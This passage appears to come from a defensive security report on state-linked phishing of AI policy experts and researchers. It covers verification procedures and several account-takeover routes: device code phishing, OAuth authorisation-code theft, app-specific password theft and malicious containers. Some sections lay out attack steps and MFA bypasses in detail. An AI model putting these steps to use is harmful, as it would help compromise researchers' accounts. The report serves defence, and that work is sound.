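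Only the combination of features makes TA419's infrastructure distinctive. The group typically registers its domains through NameSilo and routes visitors through Cloudflare's network, which hides the server's address. Both are commercial services with many legitimate customers. The domain names are more revealing. Some imitate the Heritage Foundation, the World Economic Forum and the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association, and one copies the official website of Japan's defence minister, Shinjirō Koizumi. An extortion gang would have little reason to combine those subjects with US export controls, though a government other than China's could also be interested in them.

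Some news reports state the attribution more strongly than Proofpoint does. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* ("Spies behind an Anthropic mask") says Proofpoint described the group as supported by the Chinese government, but Proofpoint's own label is the weaker "China-aligned". Beijing has long denied cyberespionage in general terms, without addressing the domains or the July messages.

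Proofpoint thinks the activity probably serves a wider Chinese effort to understand how US AI policy and regulation are developing. It mentions export controls as background, along with accusations of model distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The targets fit this explanation, since people who advise on export controls know a lot about likely rules but very little about how to build a frontier model. But the published evidence only covers the attack up to the sign-in page. Nobody has published what the operators searched for inside a mailbox, which would be much better evidence of what they wanted. Proofpoint's wording to Reuters also allows for technology theft as a second aim.

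### No publicly confirmed takeover

Nobody has publicly confirmed that TA419 took over an AI policy expert's account in the February or July campaigns. The attempts are well documented and the kit could steal a session, but this doesn't establish that it did. RBC-Ukraine reports that specialists have found no confirmation of a successful break-in or data leak, though the full extent of the activity may be larger. It does not name the specialists, so its report adds little evidence that the attempts failed.

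The press coverage of 1 October came just over twelve weeks after the first July emails and more than seven months after the February message. Until then, people who had signed in through the fake page had no particular reason to suspect it unless someone had warned them privately. The sign-in would have looked normal to them, and a disappointing folder of documents is easy to forget. An AI policy expert who remembers signing in to a shared folder after an exchange like this should therefore treat the account as possibly compromised and ask an administrator to review its sign-in records.

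## Checking an unexpected approach

TA419's first emails contained no link or file, so recipients had nothing technical to inspect. They could only judge whether the named person might have made the request. Careful people get this wrong too, because the request looks like legitimate ones they accept.

### Why careful people reply

*The Shadow of Fraud* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of social engineering research, divides a typical attack into four steps: gathering information, building a relationship, exploiting it and carrying out the attack. The target cannot see the first step and has little reason to object to the second. By the time anything risky happens, the attacker and target may have exchanged several friendly emails.

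Researchers are easy to approach because their work depends on being findable. A staff page gives an email address, a paper lists co-authors and funders, and a conference programme shows where someone will be next month. A stranger can read all of this, so a message that shows detailed knowledge of a researcher's work is poor evidence of who sent it.

Strangers also write to researchers for legitimate reasons. Editors want reviewers, organisers want speakers, and some companies pay experts by the hour for advice. A researcher who ignored all these requests would miss much of the job, but criminals imitate them. *Dream job or nightmare?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes scammers who used invitations to paid expert work, in the names of well-known brands, to steal Google logins. *Invited to a "job interview" with Netflix or OpenAI?* (Cluley, 2026) reports a similar campaign of fake job interviews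 under more than 30 brand names. These cases show how the approach works, but they are not evidence of state interest in AI researchers.

Looking up the sender can make a fake invitation more convincing if the attacker has used a real person's name. Intel 471's *Operation Fake Kickoff* examined a fake interview-booking page that displayed the names and profile pictures of real recruiters at FIFA, football's governing body. An applicant who searched for the recruiter would have found a matching photo and job. The page then required the applicant to sign in to Google with a business account.

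Replying draws the target in further. In a case that the security company Genians investigated, someone posing as a senior aide to a South Korean lawmaker emailed a person who had attended a National Assembly seminar. The email asked the recipient to fill in a payment form, which the attacker had deliberately not attached. When the recipient pointed this out, the attacker pretended to resend the form and attached a malicious compressed file, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea-linked hackers suspected of targeting National Assembly seminar attendee*. Genians thinks people are less suspicious of a file they have asked for. It linked the attempt to the North Korean group Kimsuky with only medium confidence, and did not disclose whether the attempt caused any damage.

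Some operators manage these stages much as a sales team manages customers. The French security company Stormshield analysed a platform behind fake job offers aimed at AI, blockchain and logistics businesses in the United States and Europe, 조 reported for Voice of America in *프랑스 보안업체 “북한 연계 채용 사기, 기업 50여 곳 사칭”* ("French security firm: North Korea-linked hiring scam posed as some 50 companies"). The platform included a method for collecting developers' details from the code-sharing site GitHub. It recorded who opened emails and who replied, and it limited and randomised sending to avoid spam filters. Stormshield connected the operation to North Korea with high confidence. The operation mainly targeted software developers, so it is more relevant to engineers than to policy experts.

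### What language models have changed

Language models now do much of the work of researching a target and writing to them in good English, which used to take a skilled person many hours. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how government-backed groups used the company's Gemini model in late 2025. The Iranian group APT42, whose activity overlaps with the phishing of Israeli computer scientists, gave Gemini a target's biography and used the model to devise a persona or scenario that might get a response. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up technical job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies, details that make a fake recruiter harder to detect.

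The May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that attackers asked models to map the departments and outside partners of large organisations, which helps them choose whom to approach and whom to impersonate. One attacker tried to identify the make and model of a target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it.

Models can also help attackers after the target replies. Google calls this "rapport-building phishing" when a model helps keep up a believable conversation over several exchanges before the attacker sends anything malicious. There is less evidence for this than for the use of models in research and translation, because Google's named cases mostly concern preparation. Google also said in February that it had not seen state groups gain capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

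By September, the company's chief analyst, John Hultquist, was willing to assume that every attacker used AI "in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. This is a working assumption, and it does not establish how much the tools help. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (October 2026) describes North Korean groups as expanding their use of AI, though adoption varies between groups.

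Google's November findings included fake recruiters with AI-generated profile photos. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a suspected North Korean cluster used these fake recruiters against cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The photos carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies AI-generated images. The watermark is strong evidence that a photo is artificial, but its absence does little to show that a recruiter is genuine. Some image generators don't add one, and an attacker can copy a real recruiter's photo, as in the FIFA case.

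Poor grammar has lost most of its value as a warning for the same reason. Google notes that people long relied on clumsy sentences and missing cultural knowledge to spot phishing, and that models can largely remove both. Mistakes don't prove that a human wrote the message either. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026 Google investigated an influence operation that instructed models to add typos so that posts would not look automated. The operation was spreading political messages, not phishing, but it shows how easily an operator can adjust the style. Judging strangers by their grammar was also always unfair to some honest academics, since many write in a second or third language.

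### How well people spot phishing, and what training adds

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that compared AI-written spear phishing with the work of human experts. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded who clicked a link in an email.

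| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular: a generic phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| A language model working alone | 54% |
| A language model with human help | 56% |

The gap between the generic email and the other three is large enough to take seriously, but the differences among those three are not, because each group had only about 25 people and a figure of 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The experiment also used 2024 models and a single email, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. They show that personalised messages written by a machine could already get many people to click two years before TA419's July campaign.

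The largest recent test of phishing training took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital and clinic system in California. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. They randomly assigned employees either to a control group that received no training or to one of several kinds of training, shown to those who clicked a simulated phishing link.

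Trained employees failed the tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The researchers also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how likely they were to click. One reason may be that few people read the training material. In about three-quarters of cases, employees spent a minute or less on the page.

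The subject of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. More than half of the employees had clicked at least once by the end of the eight months. A patient attacker can therefore keep trying new subjects until someone clicks.

The experiment sent single mass-produced messages to hospital employees, so it provides little direct evidence about an export-control analyst in a week-long conversation with a supposed professor. The analyst may be more alert than a busy nurse, but the attacker has also chosen the subject for her, and the holiday-policy result suggests that the choice of subject matters a great deal.

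The better argument for training is that it gets people to report sooner. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training shown after a click did not make employees more resistant to phishing, and seemed to make some more likely to click again. A button for reporting suspicious emails worked much better. Enough employees used it quickly enough for the company to detect new campaigns from their reports.

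When a campaign targets fewer than ten people, it is less likely that another target will report it, so each report is more valuable. That is a good reason to spend training time on where to report and what happens afterwards. Punishing people who click in tests gives them a reason to stay quiet after a real mistake.

AI companies have begun briefing their staff about a wider range of approaches. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in October 2026, says OpenAI warned employees that foreign spies might try to seduce them to get company secrets. In one scenario, a stranger befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, chats about their children and slowly turns the conversation to work. Anthropic and Google employees reportedly received similar warnings.

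The reported advice, such as wiping whiteboards and using privacy screens on trains, is about in-person spying and includes nothing on phishing. But the playground stranger, like TA419, builds a friendly relationship before asking for anything. Nobody has published evidence on whether the briefings work. They also reach only the companies' own staff, so a think-tank analyst or university researcher would need similar advice from elsewhere.

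### A procedure for checking

If people can't reliably recognise a deceptive message, they need a routine that works even when the message seems genuine. Starting the routine when an unconfirmed contact first asks the researcher to open something, sign in or enter a code is more practical than using it for every email. Suppose a researcher receives 200 invitations a year, one of them hostile, and wrongly suspects 5% of the honest ones. That produces about ten false alarms for one real attack, and most people would soon stop checking.

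1. **Pause before the first link, file or code.** This includes a sign-in code that the sender supplies and a command to paste into a computer, both of which can do damage without a fake login page. The pause costs a few minutes, or a day if the answer has to wait. It achieves nothing alone, and it fails when a deadline or a flattering offer persuades the recipient to skip the remaining steps.

2. **Contact the supposed sender another way.** Find an address or telephone number on the employer's website, in an older exchange or through a shared colleague, and ignore the details in the message. Ask whether the person sent this particular email, since a real project with the same name may exist. Expect to wait a day or two, and perhaps to feel awkward. This is the strongest step against an impostor who writes from outside, and it is essentially how Alex Engler exposed the false Lynne Parker.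 It can fail if the attacker controls the sender's real mailbox.

3. **Ask for the material in a form that needs no new sign-in.** The best choice is text in the body of the email, or a page on the organisation's public website. Asking for an attachment instead would exchange the risk of a stolen session for the risk of malware, as the South Korean case shows. If only a file will do, the mail service's own preview is safer than opening it on the computer, and a compressed archive from an unconfirmed sender should stay closed. Some genuine senders will refuse because a draft is confidential, so a refusal justifies more checking but proves nothing.

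4. **Open shared files only from an account that is already signed in.** Go to OneDrive or Google Drive through a bookmark and look among the files that others have shared. This takes about a minute. It avoids a fake sign-in page altogether, because the researcher never uses the sender's link. A missing file is a warning, though some real links do not put anything in that list. A file that does appear could still come from an attacker with a genuine OneDrive account, and may itself contain a harmful link.

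5. **Report the attempt, even if it failed.** Send the original message to the security team, and tell the person whose name the attacker borrowed. Keep the email, since its hidden routing data can help investigators. Reporting takes perhaps ten minutes, plus somebody else's time to examine the message. It fails when no one reads the reports, or when the attack reached a personal account that no employer looks after. In that case the mail provider's reporting function and a warning to colleagues are the best substitutes.

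Checking a message takes extra care when it comes from a colleague's correct address, because an attacker may be using the account. The attacker can reply to an email asking whether the colleague sent the message, then delete the exchange. Details from past emails don't prove who sent the message either, because the attacker can read those too. The recipient should check with the colleague outside the account, such as by phone or in person.

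A familiar voice on the phone is no longer enough to confirm who is calling. Google describes a pro-Russian influence campaign whose videos appeared to use AI voice cloning to impersonate real journalists. It is safer for the researcher to call a number listed on a university website, because an attacker can easily place a call with an imitated voice but would find it much harder to intercept the researcher's call. If the request is important and doubt remains, the researcher can set up a video call with the contact and discuss something that neither has written down. A live video imitation could conceivably defeat even this, though it would take considerably more effort than an email.

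Anyone who has entered a password or code, or approved a prompt, should skip the procedure and report the incident at once, because the attacker may already have access to the account.

### One invitation, worked through

The following people and events are invented. Hanna Vey studies chip export controls at a think tank. On Tuesday she receives a courteous email from Tomas Ridley, an economist whose work she has cited. He writes that he is planning a closed workshop and would like her opinion on a short paper. The email contains no link. It comes from a free mail service, which is unusual for a professor but does happen.

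Vey answers that she may be interested. On Wednesday she receives a link and a request for comments by Thursday evening. She has not confirmed who the sender is, so she stops before opening the link.

She finds Ridley's address on his university's website and writes a new message asking whether he emailed her on Tuesday about a workshop. She also asks the original sender to paste the paper's main questions into an email. The sender replies within minutes that the draft is confidential and must stay in the shared folder. The answer is suspicious, but a real organiser might say the same.

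Vey then opens OneDrive from her own bookmark and finds nothing from Ridley, but he might have sent her a link that works without adding the file to her list. By Thursday evening she has two weak warnings and no proof, and she lets the deadline pass.

On Friday morning Ridley's assistant replies that he is travelling and is not organising a workshop. Vey forwards the original emails to her security team, tells the assistant what happened and warns two colleagues who work on the same subject. One of them received a similar invitation on Monday and has already opened the folder. The security team can now examine that colleague's account within days of the sign-in rather than months later.

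The check took Vey about half an hour. If the invitation had been genuine, her comments would have been a day late, which most organisers would have forgiven. The check might have failed if the attacker had controlled Ridley's university mailbox, because the attacker would have sent a reassuring reply from the correct address. Only a call to Ridley's office would then have exposed the fraud.

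## Attacks that need no fake login page

A researcher who never types a password into a suspicious page can still lose an account. In 2025 and 2026, several Russia-linked groups persuaded people to grant access on the real websites of Microsoft and Google, where the address bar shows the correct name and a password manager offers the saved password as usual. Passkeys don't solve this problem, because they protect against fake sites and these victims sign in to the real ones. *Google flags Russian spies abusing real login features* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists the features the groups misuse, including device codes, OAuth permissions and app passwords. North Korean groups have also avoided fake login pages by getting a software developer to run malicious code on a work computer.

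Most of the known targets were specialists on Russia and Ukraine, NGO staff, diplomats and cryptocurrency developers. The evidence about AI researchers is therefore indirect, but they use the same account features and many receive the same kinds of invitations.

### Device code sign-in

Typing a long password on a smart television or printer is awkward, so device code sign-in shows a short code on the device instead. The owner opens the provider's website on a phone or laptop, enters the code and signs in there, and the provider then signs in the device too. This method is vulnerable because the provider can confirm who entered the code but cannot reliably tell whether that person owns the device that requested it.

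Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had been exploiting this gap since August 2024. The operators probably first contacted targets on WhatsApp, Signal or Teams, posing as a prominent person in the target's field, and built up a friendly exchange before suggesting an online meeting. The attack then ran as follows:

1. The operators asked Microsoft for a device code, as a television would.
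2. They sent the target an email that looked like a Teams invitation and presented the code as the meeting's ID.
3. The target followed the link to Microsoft's real device page, typed the supposed meeting ID and signed in.
4. Microsoft issued an access token and a refresh token to whoever had asked for the code, which was the operators.

The operators never learned the password, and MFA worked as designed. They could keep their access until someone revoked the refresh token, as long as they used it regularly.

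Once inside a mailbox, the operators searched for words including "password", "admin", "secret", "ministry" and "gov", and copied out the matching emails. The search terms suggest that the group wanted government correspondence and a way into further systems. An academic who had once emailed a colleague the login for a computing cluster would have given the operators the password and the name of the system it opens. The operators also used victims' accounts to send new device code invitations to colleagues in the same organisation. Nobody has published comparable evidence of mailbox searches by TA419.

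Microsoft published its findings on 13 February 2025 and reported the next day that the group had begun requesting codes in the name of Microsoft Authentication Broker, a genuine Microsoft component. The refresh token from the resulting sign-in let the operators register their own computer with the victim's organisation. They could then use that computer to obtain a primary refresh token, which gives access to any service the victim may use. Mandiant's *NorthSec Cloud threats presentation* explains that a primary refresh token is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary token because it links a user to a particular device, and organisations rely on that link in their rules about which devices may sign in.

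Microsoft calls the campaign successful but declined to say how many accounts or organisations it affected, according to CyberScoop's *Threat researchers spot ‘device code’ phishing attacks targeting Microsoft accounts*. A second source, the security company Volexity, first noticed Russian groups using the technique in late January 2025, when one of them took over a customer's Microsoft 365 account, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Target Microsoft 365 Accounts with Device Code Phishing* reports. Volexity considered the technique more effective than most other spear phishing. Storm-2372's targets included governments, NGOs, universities and technology companies on several continents, and Microsoft does not mention AI researchers among them.

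In 2025 Microsoft had moderate confidence that Storm-2372 worked in line with Russian interests. In July 2026 it assessed that the group was the part of Midnight Blizzard that obtains initial access. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for APT29, a group that Western investigators link to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

### From spies to a criminal service

The technique is older than these campaigns. A speaker on the threat-research podcast DISCARDED dates the earliest write-up he knows of to 2020. Microsoft's codes expire after 15 minutes, which limited the technique, because an attacker who emailed a code needed the target to read the message and finish signing in within that time. Storm-2372's meeting invitations may have helped it meet that deadline, since people tend to open an invitation just before a meeting starts.

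Criminals have since found a way around the 15-minute limit. In a campaign that Microsoft described in 2026 and connected with a phishing kit called EvilTokens, the email contained only a link. The attackers' page requested a code from Microsoft when the target opened the link, so the 15 minutes started only then. The page often copied the code to the clipboard too, so the target only had to paste it and confirm. Someone already signed in to Microsoft might not be asked for a password.

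In this campaign, the attackers compromised accounts at many organisations, then picked out people with financial or executive roles and read their mail for wire transfer details and invoices. In some cases they registered a device within ten minutes of getting in. These criminals would have little interest in an AI policy analyst, but the kit shows that device code phishing no longer requires a patient operator to time a conversation.

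State-linked groups have also kept using device codes. Volexity saw Russian groups turn away from them after the publicity of February 2025, but the change did not last. *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (Paganini, 2026) summarises a Google report on UNC7005, which Google connects with APT29. In May 2026 the group imitated the website of GLOBSEC, a real security forum. The page asked visitors for detailed registration information, including their choice of wine for a fictitious dinner, and then gave them a Microsoft device code to enter. The form still mentioned "Embassy security policy", left over from an earlier deception. After Google flagged the page, the group revised it within days and blamed "technical difficulties".

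The wine question helps disguise the code as another routine field in a conference form. AI policy experts often fill in forms like this, and few would know that filling in the last box signs in someone else's computer.

UNC7005 applied the same idea to WhatsApp, which lets people link extra devices to an account. Its pages told targets to link a device, supposedly to join a secure call or read a document, but the device belonged to the group. Some pages also requested access to the microphone and camera and sent the recordings to the group. Anyone who has followed such instructions should check the linked devices in WhatsApp's settings.

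Organisations that use Microsoft's identity service can prevent this attack with a conditional access rule that blocks device code sign-in. Microsoft recommends blocking it wherever possible and allowing it only where necessary. At a think tank, the rule would probably affect only a few meeting-room screens. It is harder to apply at an AI company, because engineers often work on remote servers without a browser and may use device codes to sign in there. The company can still exempt only those engineers.

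Without such a rule, the last safeguard is a Microsoft screen that names the application and asks the user whether to continue. A target who expects to join a Teams meeting will probably accept any name that sounds like Microsoft. Google also offers device code sign-in, and Huntress' *How OAuth 2.0 Device Code Phishing Works in Azure and Google* argues that differences between the two companies' versions greatly affect how much damage a phished code can do. An administrator should therefore check each provider separately. Personal accounts have no conditional access rules, so their owners have to rely on never entering a device code that came from another person.

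### OAuth consent and authorisation codes

Many people have allowed a calendar app to read data in their Google or Microsoft account. The app sends them to the provider, where they sign in and approve the request, and the provider gives the app tokens to access the data. This process is called OAuth consent, and it keeps the user's password hidden from the app.

Attackers can register their own application and ask users to approve it. A Russia-linked group that Google tracks as UNC5976 set up websites that looked like file-sharing services, backed by Google Cloud projects. Visitors who signed in through what appeared to be a Google prompt gave the group tokens for their accounts. Paganini writes that the group mainly went after military, aerospace and defence targets and NGOs, particularly in Ukraine and Armenia. The group set up at least twelve new domains within three months of Google disrupting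 the old ones.

An organisation can defend against this version by letting staff approve only applications that an administrator has checked. Volexity's *Phishing for Codes* describes a method that gets around this restriction by using Microsoft's own applications, which already have permission.

The method depends on a step that users normally never notice, because it takes only a moment and requires nothing from them. After a sign-in, the provider sends the user's browser back to the application with an authorisation code in the web address, and the application exchanges the code for tokens. If the browser instead stops on a page where the user can read the code, an attacker can persuade the user to send it to them.

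Volexity saw a suspected Russian group, UTA0352, do this from March 2025. The group used Signal and WhatsApp to message NGO staff who worked on human rights and had experience of Ukraine. They claimed to represent European governments, including Romania's and Bulgaria's, and offered a conversation with an ambassador or other official. Sometimes they said the ambassador would be busy for several days, which made the offer more believable.

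As the meeting approached, the operators sent the target instructions and a link to Microsoft's real sign-in page. A target who was already signed in did not have to type anything. The browser then opened a genuine Microsoft page for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, and the page displayed the authorisation code. The operators had filled in a part of the link that accepts any text to make the page seem to concern a Romanian government service. They told the target to send back the code as the final step before the meeting. In an older version of the attack, the page was blank, and the operators asked for the whole address from the address bar.

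After a target clicked the link, the operators still needed the code, so a target who became suspicious and sent nothing was safe. Researchers should never send another person a code or web address that appears after signing in, whatever reason that person gives. This rule is simple to remember and requires no knowledge of OAuth.

Anyone who holds the code can exchange it for a token that gives access to everything the user can normally access. Volexity states that the code remains usable for up to 60 days. Applications normally exchange such codes at once, so this figure is surprisingly long, and an incident plan should not depend on it. The tokens matter more, because the operators can obtain them within seconds of receiving the code.

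### One compromise that took two favours

In April 2025 Volexity investigated a second group, UTA0355, which first emailed its targets from a Ukrainian government account it had taken over. Checking the sender's address would therefore have reassured them. The email invited several people to a video conference on prosecuting atrocity crimes and contained no link. The group soon followed up with messages on Signal or WhatsApp that referred to the email.

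This group used the authorisation code to register a new device with the victim's organisation. The organisation required a further check to open the mailbox, so the operators went back to the victim and asked them to approve a two-factor prompt, claiming it would open a shared site for the conference. The victim approved it. According to logs, the operators downloaded the victim's email the day after they registered the device, through a connection that appeared to come from the victim's area.

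The extra check failed here, but it forced the operators to ask for a second favour a day later, which gave the victim another chance to notice. Volexity found that an organisation can stop the attack earlier by accepting sign-ins only from devices it manages or has approved, because the operators' device then fails even with a valid code. Volexity adds that organisations may struggle to introduce this rule quickly. In April 2025 the company knew of no conditional access setting that would block individual Microsoft applications.

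According to Cyber Security News' *Russian Hackers Spoof European Events in Targeted Phishing Attacks*, UTA0355 later built convincing registration sites for conferences such as the Belgrade Security Conference and the Brussels Indo-Pacific Dialogue, and used both OAuth and device codes to gain access. An expert on chip exports could plausibly attend either event. By that time the same groups were using several of these methods interchangeably, so an organisation that blocks one method may be targeted with another.

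### Keir Giles and the app-specific passwords

An app-specific password lets older mail programs that cannot handle MFA log in to an account without a second factor. Google's version is a random string of 16 characters. The user creates it on a settings page, copies it into the program and doesn't need to remember it.

In *Same Sea, New Phish*, Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak (2025) document how an attacker obtained several such passwords from Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia. Giles gave them his correspondence, so their report is the most detailed public account of such an attack from the victim's side.

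On 22 May 2025 Giles received an email from "Claudie S. Weber" of the US State Department, who invited him to a consultation. He receives requests like this regularly. The message came from a Gmail address, but four State Department addresses were on the CC line, including one in Weber's name. Scott-Railton and colleagues found no evidence that she exists.

The copied addresses were the most effective part of the deception, because a recipient could reasonably assume that one of the four officials would object if the message were false. But silence from a copied address is not evidence that anyone has read the message. The State Department's mail server apparently accepts messages to nonexistent addresses without returning an error, so Giles could reply to everyone and see nothing unusual.

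Giles answered that he was interested but might not be free on the proposed date. The attacker did not press him, and replied the next day suggesting that he register for a State Department platform called the "MS DoS Guest Tenant" so he could join future meetings. A PDF with official-looking markings and a revision history explained how to register. The file contained no malware, so a scan would not have flagged it.

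The attackers instructed Giles to create an app-specific password on Google's real settings page and to enter "ms.state.gov" as the name of the application. The name is only a label for the user's reference, but to Giles it looked as though he was adding a government service to his account. They then told him to send the password to his contact, supposedly to complete the registration.

Giles had trouble with this at first, and the attacker helped him. He followed the procedure on one account, but apparently not one the attacker wanted. "Weber" wrote that she had consulted the IT team, and asked for screenshots of the security settings on both his work and personal accounts. The exchange lasted more than ten rounds over several weeks. Giles later said its "unhurried pacing" helped keep it credible.

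Giles eventually created several app-specific passwords for more than one account and sent them to the attacker. After he recovered the accounts, he found a notice of a suspicious sign-in on 4 June, thirteen days after the first email. Google detected the attack, locked the affected accounts and disabled the attacker's address. Giles suspects that the attacker will alter some of the stolen material and release it selectively. Scott-Railton and colleagues think this is likely, given the attacker's record.

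An attentive person could have read every message in this exchange without finding a mistake. The English was fluent, if slightly generic, and the first email arrived during Washington office hours. The deception would probably have failed if Giles had called the State Department's public switchboard. Scott-Railton and colleagues similarly advise using a separate channel to confirm any request for information from an account or for a change to its settings.

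### How long the access lasts, and who was behind it

*What's in an ASP?* (Roncone and Shields, 2025), Google's own report on the campaign, says the attackers entered the app-specific passwords into an ordinary mail program. They could then collect new mail until somebody revoked the password, without a second authentication factor or further contact with the victim.

Google notifies the account, the recovery address and devices already signed in whenever a user creates one of these passwords. This helps protect against an intruder who creates a password secretly, but it does little when the owner has just created one on purpose. Scott-Railton and colleagues suggest that Google warn about this deception on the settings page and ask the user to approve the first connection made with a new password.

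Google's Advanced Protection Program, a free set of stricter rules for people at high risk, prevents an account from creating app-specific passwords. It would have stopped this attack on any enrolled Google account. Google has also been phasing out the older sign-in method for organisations that use Workspace, but it still offers app-specific passwords on personal Gmail accounts. The people most exposed are therefore those who use personal accounts for work, as many academics and independent analysts do. Other providers, including Apple, have similar passwords, and an organisation should disable them for anyone who doesn't need them.

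Roncone and Shields track the attackers as UNC6293 and describe them as probably sponsored by the Russian state. In June 2025 they linked the group to APT29 with low confidence. The Hacker News' *Russian APT29 Exploits Gmail App Passwords to Bypass 2FA* (2025) explains that they did so partly because earlier attacks had used similarly inventive methods against Microsoft accounts. Its headline names APT29 without qualification. Google had raised its confidence to moderate by August 2026, according to Paganini.

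Within weeks of the first public reports, the group had opened new accounts with similar names and, still posing as the State Department, written again to people who had answered its earlier messages. A researcher who has replied once will probably be approached again. The group usually has fewer than five targets at a time. It was careless in some ways, since in October 2025 it was still using screenshots from June. By June 2026 it had also begun asking people to sign in to a legitimate service and send back a web address or "verification code", the same request that Volexity had documented a year earlier.

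### The developer's own computer

All the methods so far require the victim to approve something on a provider's website. But a software developer can give away access without visiting a sign-in page, because the credentials are already on the computer. Developers keep cloud service keys in files so their programs can use those services without asking for a password each time, and their browsers hold live sessions. Any program the developer runs may be able to read both.

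Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons H2 2025 Report* (2025) describes two such intrusions between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 by UNC4899, a group that Google attributes with high confidence to North Korea. The group contacted an employee of one organisation on Telegram and an employee of the other on LinkedIn, offering freelance programming work. It persuaded each of them to use a work computer to run a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Developers routinely share containers, but these installed malware that gave the group control of the computer.

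At the organisation that used Google Cloud, the group took credentials from the employee's computer and explored the company's systems. It found further keys but could not use them because they required MFA. It sent MFA requests to the legitimate users, but they approved none. Eventually the group noticed that the employee's account had administrative rights over the whole project. It used those rights to switch MFA off, entered the systems it wanted, and switched MFA back on to avoid attention. Several days after the first Telegram message, it withdrew cryptocurrency worth several million dollars.

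The other organisation used Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and had better defences. The group found long-term access keys in a file on the employee's computer, but company policy allowed sensitive actions only with temporary credentials, and getting those required an MFA device. The group could not register a new device because registration required approval from an existing one. It then probably stole the session cookies from the employee's browser. It used them to replace program files on the company's website with altered versions that triggered a transfer from a customer organisation's cryptocurrency wallet. The group again stole several million dollars.

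MFA slowed the attackers in both cases but failed for different reasons. The first organisation let an everyday account disable MFA. The second did not, but anyone who had a session cookie could use that session. The second organisation had also replaced long-lived keys with temporary ones, which is good practice but does not protect a session that is already open.

### What carries over to AI engineers

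The same approach could easily work against AI engineers. They run other people's code all the time, for example to reproduce a published result or test a new model, so few of them would find a request to try a container odd. They also keep credentials for cloud storage and rented computing power on the same machines. The fake job platform that Stormshield analysed was aimed partly at AI businesses, so North Korean recruiters are already interested in these people.

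The group's method of making money applies less well to stealing AI research. A cryptocurrency transfer is quick and usually irreversible, so one short session can be enough. Someone who wants model weights has to find them, get permission to read them and copy a very large amount of data without setting off an alarm. Each step gives the company a chance to intervene. UNC4899 mainly targets cryptocurrency and blockchain firms, and Google's description doesn't show the group looking for AI research.

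The AWS case is closer to tampering than to the theft of weights, because the attackers changed files that other people's computers then ran. An engineer who can alter training code or a company's published software has similar power, and so does an attacker with that engineer's session. Google also suspects that UNC4899 exploited JumpCloud, a company whose software manages other firms' computers and accounts, to enter a software supplier and then the supplier's cryptocurrency customers. Attackers could reach an AI company in the same way by deceiving a supplier's employee, even if the company's own staff made no mistake.

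Attackers also use malicious downloads against people who don't write software. In late May 2026, UNC7005 wrote to academics, diplomats and Russia researchers in the United States and offered them a "Summit Companion App", supposedly needed to read a document in support of Ukraine. Paganini reports that Windows users who downloaded it received Vidar and Mac users received Atomic, two commercial programs that steal saved passwords and cookies from browsers.

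No single setting blocks this route. The most useful precaution is to run unfamiliar code on a separate machine, or in a temporary cloud environment, that holds no work credentials and no signed-in browser. A Docker container on an everyday laptop is a poor substitute, as the attacks on both of UNC4899's victims showed. Organisations should also remove administrative rights from accounts used for daily work and prevent those accounts from being used to disable MFA. Finding and removing an attacker's existing access requires separate steps, which differ for each route.

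| Route | Legitimate purpose | What the attacker asks for | What the attacker receives | How long it lasts | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device code sign-in | Signing in a television or printer | Type a supplied code on Microsoft's real page | Access and refresh tokens, sometimes enough to register a device | Code: 15 minutes. Refresh token: 90 days, restarting at each use | A conditional access rule that blocks device codes |
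| OAuth consent and authorisation codes | Connecting an application to an account | Approve an application, or send back a code or address shown after sign-in | Tokens for mail, files and other data | Code: up to 60 days according to Volexity. Tokens: until they expire or someone revokes them | Administrator approval for applications. For codes, sign-in only from managed devices |
| App-specific password | Older mail programs that cannot handle MFA | Create a password on the real settings page and send it | Mailbox access without a second proof | Until someone revokes it | Google's Advanced Protection Program, or disabling these passwords across the organisation |
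| Developer's computer | Running a collaborator's or client's code | Run a container or install an app | Cloud keys, saved passwords and live sessions | Keys: until someone replaces them. Sessions: until they expire or someone ends them | No single setting. Run unfamiliar code where there are no credentials |

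## Why network and mail defences miss these attacks

Device code phishing and the OAuth methods work through Microsoft's and Google's own websites. A relay attack starts with a fake page, but the attacker then uses the stolen session at Microsoft or Google. Little or none of this has to touch the employer's network, so an organisation can spend heavily on defending it and still lose an account without recording anything unusual.

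The defences in question are perimeter controls, which work at the edge of an organisation's network or mail system. Firewalls and mail filters are examples, and so is a VPN, an encrypted connection that lets staff reach the network from elsewhere. The argument that they miss these attacks runs as follows:

1. A perimeter control separates inside from outside. It screens whatever crosses the boundary and gives more trust to whatever is already inside.
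2. Cloud services are outside that boundary, and staff reach them from home, hotels and phones.
3. The effective boundary is therefore the identity check at sign-in.
4. An attacker who passes the check looks like a permitted user.
5. There may then be no malware, no exploited software flaw and no forbidden connection to observe.

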